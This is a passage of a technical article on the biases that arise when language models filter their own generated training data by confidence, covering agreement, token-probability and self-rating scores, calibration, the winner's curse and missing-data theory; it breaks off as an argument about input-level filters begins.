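# Selection bias when models filter their own training data by confidence

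## How a model selects its own training data

Self-filtering is a way of building a machine-learning model's training data from the model's own answers. The model answers a large set of questions, a program gives each answer a confidence score for how sure the model is of it, and the developers train the model only on the answers with high scores. "Sure" here means only that the score is high and implies nothing about an inner state.

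Self-filtering is attractive because questions are easy to collect, while correct answers often take an expert's time. It uses the model's own answer, called a pseudo-label, in place of the correct one. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, observe that language models now routinely learn from text that models wrote. Some developers do this deliberately, as in self-filtering, by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on its own output. Anyone who trains on recent web pages does it by accident.

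### One round of the loop

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version of this process on PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They started with questions without answers, some of them from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The model wrote 32 worked solutions to each question, choosing words with some randomness so that the solutions differed. A program then extracted the final answers and counted how often each one appeared.

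One problem asks what a family pays for a 10-dollar appetizer and four 20-dollar main courses, with a 20% tip. Huang and colleagues print three solutions. Two add the tip to the full 90 dollars and get 108, while the third leaves out the appetizer and gets 96. Because 108 is the most common answer, the developers put the two solutions that reach it into the training set and discard the third. They then fine-tune the model on the selected solutions as if a teacher had written them, without looking up the correct answer.

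After training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K's test problems rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. The original model had reached 74.4% by voting over many attempts, so the training seems to have moved most of the benefit of voting into the single attempt. That can only help if the votes are mostly right. On GSM8K they were, and winning answers that more solutions agreed on were correct more often.

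Many pipelines discard examples that score below a threshold, and many repeat the whole procedure. In each new round, the newly trained model answers the pool again and its new scores determine what it trains on next, so both the answers and the scorer change. Over many rounds, training on model output can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and eventually of accuracy.

### Four ways to score confidence

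The most direct score is token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers have smaller products because they have more factors, so people usually correct for length. The score measures how expected the wording was. For example, "Paris" and "the French capital, Paris" give the same answer with different probabilities. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that a low value may reflect properties of language other than the model's confidence in the answer.

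Agreement among samples gets round this by looking only at final answers. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, write the score of an answer *a* to a question *x* as

C(a | x) = (1/N) Σ 1[a = aᵢ]

where the aᵢ are the answers from N attempts, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Six matching answers out of eight give 0.75. The formula measures how concentrated the model's answers are. If the model has learned a mistake thoroughly, the answers will concentrate on the mistake.

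For self-rating, a program asks the model whether its own answer is true and records the probability, called P(True), that the model gives to the word "true". Jang and colleagues apply this to the reasoning as well as the answer, rating either the whole solution or each step, because a vote on final answers can keep solutions with bad reasoning. In their example, a question asks for the temperature of water that has formed a rigid lattice. A vote keeps a solution that reaches the correct answer, 0°C, by wrongly treating all the other options, which include 32°C, as boiling points.

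Stated confidence is the simplest measure of confidence to obtain. The model writes "85%" or "almost certainly" next to its answer, so developers can use it even when they have no access to the model's probabilities. Because the model produces it in response to a request, it can change with the wording of that request.

### Three kinds of filter

Suppose a model answers each question eight times. On question A, seven answers are 108 and one is 96. On question B, four answers are 12, three are 15 and one is 20.

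An input-level filter keeps or discards a whole question. With an agreement threshold of 0.75, it keeps question A and drops question B, regardless of which answer a particular attempt produced. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of filter to train a model that judges answers about images. It keeps a question with a short, closed answer only if at least five sampled responses are identical.

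A response-level filter keeps or drops each answer based on that answer's own score. On question A, it keeps the seven answers that equal 108 and drops the answer of 96. Huang and colleagues filter this way on their ordinary training questions. They keep every question, however small its majority, and drop only the solutions that disagree with the majority answer. For extra questions that the model generated, they added an input-level filter that kept only the questions with a highly confident answer.

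A correctness filter ignores confidence and keeps answers that match a reference answer or pass an outside check. If the right answer to question B is 15, the filter keeps the three 15s and drops the more common 12s. Lin and colleagues also tried this filter in place of the majority vote, using the answers that came with their datasets.

The choice matters because each filter distorts the data differently. An input-level filter changes the mix of questions. A response-level filter also changes the mix of answers to each question, so the training data no longer show that one answer in eight was 96. A correctness filter removes any question that the model got wrong on every attempt, but it does not keep a wrong answer just because the model gave it often.

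### Calibration, temperature and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if it makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, 80 of them should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Real models miss this target by varying amounts, and the usual summary of the miss is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

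ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the ECE is 60/100 × 0.1 = 0.06.

Temperature is a single number that makes a model more or less confident in all its predictions. A model converts raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, and dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 makes those probabilities more even. With two options at 80% and 20%, a temperature of 2 gives 67% and 33%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 94% and 6%. Mattei and Loureiro explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that the order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues cut the expected calibration error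 (ECE) of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting one temperature on labelled examples outside the training set. In text generation, temperature also controls randomness. Huang and colleagues sampled their 32 solutions at a temperature of 0.7.

Mattei and Loureiro say that language models tend to be fairly well calibrated after their first training phase, but that both reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning worsen their calibration. A model that filters its own data after such training may therefore start with miscalibrated confidence scores.

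Discrimination, a separate property from calibration, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. A model that is right 57% of the time and gives every answer 57% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

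Sumit and colleagues began with the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, which shows how much calibration and ranking can differ. It answered 57.3% of 600 multiple-choice questions correctly with an average confidence of 96.3%, which gave an ECE of 0.391. Dividing its logits by a temperature of about 10.5 reduced the ECE to 0.074 on questions that weren't used to choose the temperature. Its AUROC was 0.711, and changing the temperature generally can't fix a poor ranking.

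A filter that keeps the top half of the answers depends only on how the score ranks them. With a fixed threshold such as 0.95, calibration matters too, since an overconfident model will pass more of its mistakes. The choice of score also matters. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared scores on 100 trivia questions for two model families. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, between 4% and 9% of the same answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. The comparison includes only 17 errors and uses three extra samples, far fewer than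 the 32 that Huang and colleagues drew, so stated confidence may not outperform agreement in other set-ups.

### From pseudo-labels to language models

Self-training, the use of a model's own predictions as labels, is much older than language models. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, note that it has been around for decades. Pseudo-labelling became a standard form of self-training in image classification with few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, describe how the predicted class becomes the training target when its probability exceeds a preset threshold. The target is normally a hard label. If the model gives 0.96 to "cat" and 0.04 to "dog", the target is "cat" with probability 1, whereas a soft label would keep both probabilities.

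FixMatch popularized a simple version of the rule. It flips or shifts an unlabelled image slightly and records the model's prediction. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, FixMatch uses that class as the label and trains the model to predict it for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. Otherwise it skips the image at that step, though the image may pass later as the model grows more confident. Sohn and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 on every dataset except ImageNet. With four labelled images per class, they reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

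A high threshold also excludes correct pseudo-labels. In *SoftMatch*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) measured this on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points and four labelled examples, where a FixMatch-style threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. A method with looser, adaptive thresholds admitted more, but about 16% of the pseudo-labels it used were wrong. Their method gives less confident examples a smaller weight instead of excluding them.

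The practice reached language models through majority voting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the vote as a way to get better answers from an already trained model, and suggested that the votes could also estimate uncertainty and supply data for fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues used them to supply fine-tuning data within the year. Their loop contains no true labels, whereas FixMatch trains on true labels together with its pseudo-labels, so the true labels counteract its mistakes.

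### Current use

Developers still use several variants of this method to build training data. Jang and colleagues combine a model's ratings of its own reasoning and answer, and train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to prefer the higher-scoring of two solutions. They therefore rank examples, while others apply a threshold. Lin and colleagues at Meta ran their filter and retrained their judge for four rounds.

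*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger case, in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model to write and check mathematical proofs. To label each new proof, the checker examines it many times. If no examination finds a legitimate flaw, the proof gets full marks. If enough examinations give the same lowest score, and further checks confirm the flaws they report, the proof gets that score. The pipeline discards the remaining proofs or sends them to human experts, so its automatic labels cover only proofs that the checker confidently judges sound or flawed. In the last two rounds of training, the pipeline replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

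Work from late 2026 focuses more on the cases that confidence filtering removes. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) starts from the view that the problems worth learning from are those a model is unsure about, and that votes fail on these problems. On 28% of the 9,218 problems where at most six of eight attempts by Qwen3-4B agreed, fewer than half of the attempts gave the same answer, compared with 9% of the full set of 29,434 problems. The method therefore uses easier problems, on which attempts agree more often, to isolate parts of the hard ones. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) goes further and discards generated questions on which every attempt agrees, because the model can already solve them. But it first applies a confidence check, which discards a question unless the model reaches its own proposed answer again in a fresh context.

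These designs differ in whether they discard high-confidence or low-confidence examples. The older, simpler ones discard low-confidence examples, although the trained model will still get questions like these. What does a model learn when its training data exclude the examples it was unsure about?

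## Which cases the filter discards and which errors it keeps

Self-filtering discards some right answers and keeps some wrong ones, so the cases it removes are not exactly the wrong answers or the questions that the model can't answer. They are exactly the uncertain cases only if "uncertain" is defined as scoring below the threshold.

### A pool of 1,000 questions

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 questions in three groups, and the model answers each question once. To keep the arithmetic simple, every answer in a group has the same confidence score.

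| Group | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 475 | 25 |
| Middling | 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 180 | 120 |
| Hard | 200 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 20 | 180 |

A threshold of 0.9 keeps the easy group and discards the other two. This raises accuracy from 67.5% in the whole pool to 95% in the kept cases, which is the purpose of filtering. The filter removes 300 of the 325 wrong answers, but it also removes 200 of the 675 right ones. The 25 remaining errors go into the training set as if they were correct.

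Lowering the threshold to 0.7 brings back the middling group, which adds 180 right answers and 120 wrong ones. No threshold can remove the easy group's 25 errors without discarding the whole group, because its right and wrong answers have the same score.

The kept cases also make the model look better calibrated than it is. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 2 points in the easy group, 15 in the middling group and 40 in the hard group. The ECE is 0.02 on the kept cases but 0.135 on the whole pool.

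The numbers in the table are invented, but *Simplify, Agree, Distill* contains real ones with a similar pattern. The experiment collected eight answers from Qwen3-4B for each of 29,434 mathematics problems and compared the most common one with a reference answer. At most six attempts agreed on 9,218 of the problems, and for about half of those, the most common answer was correct and shared by at least four attempts. Subtracting the 9,218 problems from the overall figures gives an accuracy of roughly 93% on the other 20,216. A filter that required seven matching answers out of eight would therefore keep around 1,500 wrong pseudo-labels and discard about 4,600 right ones.

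There may be no natural threshold that separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. *RESTRAIN* (2025) plots the majority answer's accuracy against the number of votes for it, using a trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy drops almost linearly as the number of votes falls.

### Why a score comes out low

A confidence score is a single number, so it doesn't show why the model's answers vary or why its probabilities are low. The cause determines what the training data lose when the filter discards low-confidence examples.

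Filtering by agreement can discard questions because they are ambiguous. "How far is Portland from Boston?" has one answer for Portland, Maine, and another for Portland, Oregon. If half the model's attempts assume Maine and half assume Oregon, agreement is 0.5, even if every distance is correct for the city assumed. Discarding such questions gives the model fewer chances to learn to ask for clarification.

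Other questions have several valid answers. Asked for a prime number above 10, a model might answer 11, 13 or 17 on different attempts and get a low agreement score even though all three are correct. An input-level filter would drop this question. A response-level filter that keeps the majority answer would leave only one of the three numbers, which teaches the model to give less varied answers. Differences in notation can also lower the agreement score, because a program that counts matching answers can treat two formats of the same answer as different. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an exact-match check marked some right answers as wrong because the symbol π appeared in two formats.

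Discarding a case seems most reasonable when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the pseudo-label would probably be wrong. Sampling more answers and keeping the best-rated ones doesn't help much in such cases. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers to each of 3,610 factual questions and had the same model rate them. Keeping only the highly rated answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model they tried, including one with 72 billion parameters that started at 41% accuracy. Their explanation is that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. On school arithmetic, however, the medium-sized and large models gained from rating their own answers.

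This comparison is between answers to the same question. A score can fail to rank those answers correctly and still separate questions the model can answer from questions it can't, as the trivia results of Meyer and colleagues suggest. In that case, the filter removes entire questions that the model can't answer, which could have served as examples of when to say "I don't know".

Unfamiliar wording can also lower a score. The model may assign lower token probabilities to a correct answer when the question is in a rare dialect or an odd format. Discarding such examples removes practice on inputs that the original training data already covered thinly. If one group of users tends to write that way, the filter will discard more of that group's questions.

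A long problem may score low even though the model can do each step. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* illustrates this with a toy model in which a problem is a chain of *k* steps. The model gets each step right with a probability of at most *p*, independently of the others, and two attempts reach the same final answer only if they match at every step. The probability that two attempts agree is then at most *p*ᵏ. For ten steps at 90% each, that limit is about 35%. The toy model leaves out the fact that real models often repeat the same mistake, which would raise agreement, but it still explains why an agreement filter favors short problems. The training set then has less material on combining steps, which may be the skill the model most needs to practice.

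Finally, a score from a few samples depends partly on chance. If a model gives the same answer to a question 75% of the time, that question may pass a threshold of 0.75 in one set of eight attempts and fail it in the next. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on success rates, the share of attempts that give the correct answer, using a small Qwen model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They counted a problem as hard if its success rate was 10% or less. When they listed the hard problems twice, with 8 to 16 attempts per problem each time, only 63% to 73% of the problems on either list were on both. They project that reaching 90% would take about 242 attempts per problem.

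Most of the disagreement concerned problems close to the threshold. Training pipelines often use about eight attempts per question, so which borderline questions they keep is partly random. The pseudo-label can also be unstable. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) points out that when the two leading answers have similar vote shares, a new set of samples may reverse their order. Its filter therefore requires the top answer to have a clear lead.

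### Confident errors and the winner's curse

Some confident errors are mistakes the model has learned thoroughly. In one example from *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, six of eight attempts at a problem whose correct answer is 296 made the same slip. A filter with a threshold of 0.75 would accept the wrong answer, and taking more samples would probably only repeat it.

Other errors pass the filter by luck. A confidence score combines information about the answer with noise, so an answer can pass the threshold because it is good or because noise raised its score. Selecting high scores therefore favors answers whose scores are inflated by noise. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

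A simple example shows the size of the effect. Let *T* be the true log-odds that an answer is right, log(p/(1−p)), so 0 means a 50% chance. Suppose *T* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is *S* = *T* + *e*, where the noise *e* has the same distribution and is independent of *T*. If a filter keeps the top half of the answers by score, their mean score is 1.13, but their mean true log-odds is only 0.56. These means correspond to probabilities of about 76% and 64%.

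The general rule for this model is

E[T | S] = S × var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

When the true values and the noise have equal variances, on average half of a high score is noise. A stricter threshold selects better answers, but their scores overstate the true values by more. In the top tenth, the mean score is 2.48 and the mean true value is 1.24, which correspond to probabilities of about 92% and 78%.

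Agreement scores are noisy when there are few samples. If a model gives a particular answer to a question 60% of the time, there is a 0.6⁴, or 13%, chance that four samples will all give that answer and the question will get a perfect score of 1.00. If the answer is wrong, it enters the training set with the same score as an answer the model gives every time. With eight samples, the probability falls to 1.7%. More samples therefore let fewer errors through by chance, but they don't filter out mistakes that the model makes almost every time.

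Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a related setting, where a program selects instructions instead of training examples. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and the program kept the best of four rewrites whenever it scored higher than the current instruction on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang then tested the final instructions on 600 other items. With 16 items for selection, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on the other 600. With 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points.

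With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the best rewrite's measured lead over the average rewrite remained on fresh items, so the one-half in the normal model would be near the favorable end of that range. The exact figures don't carry over to a filter on training examples, partly because these loops kept reusing the same test items. But the underlying problem is the same, and in both cases it shrinks as the measurements become more precise.

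### What a calibrated score changes

The winner's curse has a limit. Suppose the score *c* is calibrated on the question pool, and the filter keeps an answer if *c* is at least the threshold *τ*. For anyone who already knows *c*, the fact that it passed the threshold is no further information, so

E[correct | c, c ≥ τ] = c

If the confidence scores are calibrated, they remain calibrated on the cases the filter keeps. For example, answers with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time both before and after filtering, so 5% of those kept are still wrong. A model trained on the kept cases may still be overconfident.

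In the normal model, the correction is to halve every score. This keeps the answers in the same order, so the top half contains the same answers, but their mean score falls to 0.56, which matches their mean true value.

The correction does change the order when some scores are noisier than others. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the standard Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior (an assumption about which values are likely before any measurement) and then ranks the results. Suppose four out of four samples agree on one question and 30 out of 32 agree on another. The raw scores are 1.00 and 0.94. If every underlying rate was equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian estimates are 0.83 and 0.91, so the second question ranks higher.

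The weak point of this remedy is the prior. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, reviews the puzzling result that Bayesian conclusions about a treatment seem to stay the same even if someone picked the treatment for its extreme results. Senn offers an explanation, but also finds a "disturbing dependence" of the conclusions on the prior. Developers who use self-filtering therefore need some labelled examples from a similar pool to decide how far to shrink the scores, even though the method's appeal was that it needed no labels.

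Even if a score is calibrated on average, it may not match the accuracy of the answers that are kept when the selection uses anything besides the score. Suppose half of the answers with a score of 0.9 are about arithmetic and 98% right, while the other half are about history and 82% right. Together they are 90% right, so the score is calibrated. If a second rule, such as a minimum length, then removes most of the arithmetic answers, the accuracy of the remaining answers drops towards 82%, although their scores are still 0.9.

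In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large such an error can get. They simulated a system that assigns refugees to cities based on predictions of where each person would find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance, but the common method of evaluating such systems, which relies on a predictive model, reported gains of around 60%. A separate theoretical analysis shows that this can happen even when predictions are accurate, stable and well calibrated. Predictions can be nearly unbiased on the data as a whole but biased where data are sparse, and a system that always picks the option with the best prediction will exploit those biases.

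That system compares several predictions for each person. A pipeline that samples many answers to a question and keeps the highest-scoring one is similar, so the warning applies to it too. A threshold on one calibrated score is safer, as long as the calibration data resemble the pool.

### Hard questions in self-generated data

Most measurements of what filtering removes come from correctness filters, not confidence filters. Correctness filters also thin out the hard questions. If a model attempts each question *M* times and the question's pass rate is *p*, the filter keeps *Mp* solutions on average, so harder questions keep proportionally fewer.

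With eight attempts at each question in the pool of 1,000, a correctness filter would keep about 3,800 solutions to easy questions, 1,440 to middling ones and 160 to hard ones. Hard questions make up 20% of the pool but would supply only 3% of the kept solutions, and about 43% of them (0.9⁸) would have no kept solution. The confidence filter with a threshold of 0.9 removes even more, discarding every hard and middling question.

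Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found this pattern in part of MetaMathQA, a training set that GPT-3.5 generated from existing problems. The original problems come from MATH, where people have assigned each problem to one of five difficulty levels. The hardest level was the largest in MATH, but 51.1% of its problems had no correct solution in the generated set, and solutions to the hardest problems made up only 10.5% of the total. This isn't strictly self-filtering, because GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions for other models to learn from, but the pass rate affects how many solutions are kept in the same way. The bias was weaker for GSM8K, where most questions are easy enough that at least one attempt succeeds.

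A model can solve many hard problems if it gets enough attempts. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open mathematics model, could solve 90% of a sample of 500 MATH problems at least once in a little over 100 attempts. They used this model to build two better-balanced training sets. For the first, they generated solutions until each question had 40 correct ones. For the second, they collected more correct solutions for harder questions, up to 192 for the hardest. They capped the number of attempts per question in both. Models trained on these sets scored higher on average across six benchmarks than models trained on a set of the same size built with equal attempts per question.

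*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the idea that takes less compute. Its pipeline makes two attempts at every problem, ten more at those still unsolved, and another 100 at any that remain.

In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) studied models that train on their own solutions. They use "tail narrowing" to mean the gradual disappearance of questions that a model rarely solves. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters attempt each question from three mathematics datasets eight times, and kept only the correct solutions. This removed every question that a model never solved, from 20.2% of questions for DeepSeek-Math-7B to 47.4% for Llama2-7B. The models' solutions were also shorter than the datasets' original solutions and used more predictable wording.

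Ding and colleagues tested whether the missing questions mattered by adding a reference solution for every GSM8K question that a model had failed on all attempts. Accuracy improved across the models and numbers of attempts they tested. This is good evidence that the discarded questions had training value, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of restoring hard questions from the effect of adding correct solutions that the model hadn't written itself.

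Their remedy, guided self-improvement, gives the model hints when it retries questions that it solved in fewer than half of its attempts. The hint may be the correct answer, a full reference solution, feedback from a larger model or the first few steps of a solution. After ordinary self-improvement, Llama3-8B averaged 36.9% accuracy on test questions from the same three datasets, slightly worse than the 37.3% it averaged after fine-tuning on the original solutions. With the first steps as hints, its average rose to 41.6%.

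Covering more questions did not guarantee high accuracy. With full reference solutions as hints, the model wrote correct solutions for 99.8% of the questions, compared with 90.2% with partial ones, but accuracy after training was only 39.1%. Ding and colleagues observed that a model given the full solution tends to skip steps, so the solutions it writes may be worse training material.

The same imbalance appears in models that work with images. When Guo, Xi and colleagues applied a correctness filter to Qwen2-VL-7B, the easiest of five difficulty levels supplied about half of the kept solutions and the hardest supplied almost none, although the levels were roughly equal in size beforehand. They defined difficulty by how often the same model solved each question in 64 attempts, so a good part of the imbalance follows from the definition. The MATH figures are more convincing because people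 chose those levels without reference to the model. But Guo, Xi and colleagues also tried repeating the correct solutions until every solved question appeared equally often. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.0% to 42.8%, and since it added no new solutions, the gain must come from the balance of the data.

A correctness filter removes the confident errors, but two experiments suggest that it isn't always the better choice, even where reference answers exist. Lin and colleagues found that majority voting let through more examples per round than their correctness filter. The judge trained on the larger, less accurate set did better on two groups of test questions, by 8.6% and 9.5% on average. Cutting the majority-vote set to the size of the correctness-filtered set reduced the judge's performance, so part of the advantage came from quantity.

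*MILES* (2026) reports a smaller test, which used GPT-4.1-mini's confident answers to train a component that selects stored instructions. The confident answers were more accurate than the full set, but some were still wrong. On a set of competition problems, removing the wrong ones left accuracy about the same or slightly lower, probably because fewer problems remained to learn from. In these two cases, losing examples did at least as much harm as keeping some confident errors.

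## When missing-data theory lets the discarded cases be ignored

Surveys have the same problem as self-filtering, because people who answer may differ from those who don't. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that made data missing and still draw correct conclusions. This depends mainly on why the values are missing, not on how many are missing.

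### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

Let x be a question, y* its correct answer and y the model's answer. Let s be 1 if the filter keeps the case and 0 if it discards it. Missing-data theory distinguishes three situations:

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(s = 1 | x, y*) = P(s = 1). The chance that the filter keeps a case depends on neither the question nor the answer.
- Missing at random (MAR): P(s = 1 | x, y*) = P(s = 1 | x). The chance may depend on the question, but not on the correct answer once the question is known.
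- Missing not at random (MNAR): the chance depends on the correct answer even when the question is known.

The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because a process that discards every long question can still be MAR. *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. If doctors tend not to label poor-quality images, the missing labels are MAR, because the quality is visible in the image. If doctors label sick patients first, the missing labels are missing not at random (MNAR).

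Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's 1976 paper doesn't mention MCAR and instead uses a condition called "observed at random". They also found that Rubin's definition of MAR covers only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, while most later authors apply the condition to every pattern that could have occurred. A filter that uses only the question satisfies both definitions.

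Under MAR, the discarded cases drop out of the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given the model's parameters θ. A kept case with a known correct answer contributes P(s = 1 | x) × P(y* | x; θ). For a discarded case, the analyst has to sum over every possible answer a:

Σ P(s = 0 | x) × P(a | x; θ) = P(s = 0 | x)

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so θ disappears from this term. Fitting the model to the kept cases alone therefore gives the same estimate of θ as fitting all the data together with a model of the filter. Under MNAR, the chance of discarding a case depends on a, so that chance stays inside the sum and θ doesn't disappear.

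Rubin's second condition for this kind of inference is that the parameters of the missing-data process must be distinct from θ, meaning that knowing one must not restrict the possible values of the other. A filter built from a frozen earlier model meets this condition because its parameters are fixed before the new training starts.

*Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) deals with a harder problem, in which data come from two overlapping groups. The chance that a label is missing depends on the margin, a measure of how clearly a data point belongs to one group. These labels are missing at random (MAR), but the margin depends on the same parameters the analyst wants to estimate. The pattern of missing labels therefore contains information about the boundary between the groups, so the method models this pattern instead of ignoring it.

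### Which condition each filter meets

If an input-level filter computes its score from the question alone, the correct answer y* is missing at random (MAR). This holds even when the score is agreement among eight attempts, because the randomness in the attempts is independent of y* given the question.

Such a filter can still fail a separate condition called positivity, which requires P(s = 1 | x) to be above 0 for every kind of question the model will be given. If the score is a fixed function of the question, such as the probability of the model's most likely answer, every question that scores below the threshold has P(s = 1 | x) = 0.

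Filtering by agreement among sampled answers gives a less sharp cutoff. Suppose a filter requires six matching answers out of eight. A question passes 29% of the time if the model is evenly split between two answers, but only 0.6% of the time if it is evenly split among five. Positivity technically holds, but the training set will contain almost none of the most uncertain questions.

A response-level filter selects on y. Among the answers it keeps, the share of each answer to a given question is

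P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x)

In the earlier example of 108 and 96, the share of 108 rises from 7/8 to (7/8 × 1) / (7/8) = 1. Whether an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, so the model's answers are MNAR. The same filter can still be MAR for the correct answer, because the sampled answers depend only on the question and chance. So it matters whether the training is meant to teach the model correct answers or preserve its uncertainty.

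A correctness filter uses y* directly, which distorts the data when the same question can have different correct answers. In the earlier question about the distance from Portland to Boston, suppose 60% of the people asking mean the Portland in Maine and 40% mean the one in Oregon. If the model assumes Maine 90% of the time, the filter keeps 54% of all cases as correct answers about Maine (0.6 × 0.9) and 4% as correct answers about Oregon (0.4 × 0.1). Maine's share rises from 60% of the original cases to 93% of those kept.

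Even when a question has only one correct answer, a rejection contains information about it. If all eight attempts gave 12 and the filter rejected them, the correct answer isn't 12. Under the definition Seaman and colleagues use, data are missing at random (MAR) only if replacing the missing values with other possible values wouldn't change the probability of the observed pattern of missingness. These data aren't MAR, because the filter would have kept the question if the correct answer were 12.

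MAR can also fail when the filter uses information that the model doesn't get in training. Suppose half the people asking about Portland mean the city in Maine and half mean the one in Oregon. A filter with access to their locations keeps 90% of the Maine cases and 30% of the Oregon ones. If the training data contain only the bare question, 75% of the kept cases will be about Maine. The data are MAR given the question and the location, but MNAR given the question alone. An unrecorded influence like this can make the errors in the selection and outcome equations correlated, which is the problem Heckman's selection model addresses.

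Leaving out the random sampling seed doesn't cause this problem for y*, because the seed is unrelated to the correct answer. The seed does affect both which answer the model gives and whether a response-level filter keeps that answer.

### False labels among the kept cases

These definitions assume that the recorded values are true, but a pseudo-label is an imputation, a predicted value that fills a gap. Under MAR, the kept and discarded cases have the same distribution of correct answers for a given question, but the pseudo-labels may still be wrong.

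Missing cases and false labels are therefore separate problems, and fixing one can worsen the other. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned some low-confidence images to an image classifier's training set. A second network selected the images and replaced their pseudo-labels with corrected soft labels.

On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 100 true labels, this reduced one method's error rate from 38.1% to 34.9%. Correcting the labels of randomly chosen images instead gave 36.6%. Returning the chosen images with their original pseudo-labels was worse than leaving them out. Results varied by several percentage points between runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. However, the full method reduced the average error in all 30 combinations of base method and dataset setting that Jiang and colleagues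 tested.

Calibrated scores don't remove the problem of false labels. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) examines a case where researchers want to compare an outcome between two groups but know the group of only a few people. A classifier gives everyone else a probability of belonging to the first group, and the researchers use a threshold to turn these probabilities into labels.

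For example, suppose half of the people have a 0.8 probability of belonging to the first group and the other half have a 0.2 probability, and both are calibrated. A threshold of 0.5 puts everyone with 0.8 in the first group and everyone with 0.2 in the second. As a result, 20% of the people in each group belong in the other. If the true difference in outcome between the groups is 10 points, the researchers will measure only 6.

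Kurbucz derives a formula for this shrinkage that also allows for control variables, such as age. Researchers can calculate the shrinkage without knowing anyone's true group. The remedy is to use the probabilities directly, but the scores must be calibrated at every value of the control variables, not just on average, and must contain information that the controls lack. If the score depends only on the controls, the method can't separate the effect of the group from theirs. This analysis concerns a regression, not the training of a language model, but both procedures treat a probability as a certainty.

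### Is a filter that uses only the question harmless?

One might think that an input-level filter is harmless because it uses only x. A full version of that argument needs five premises:

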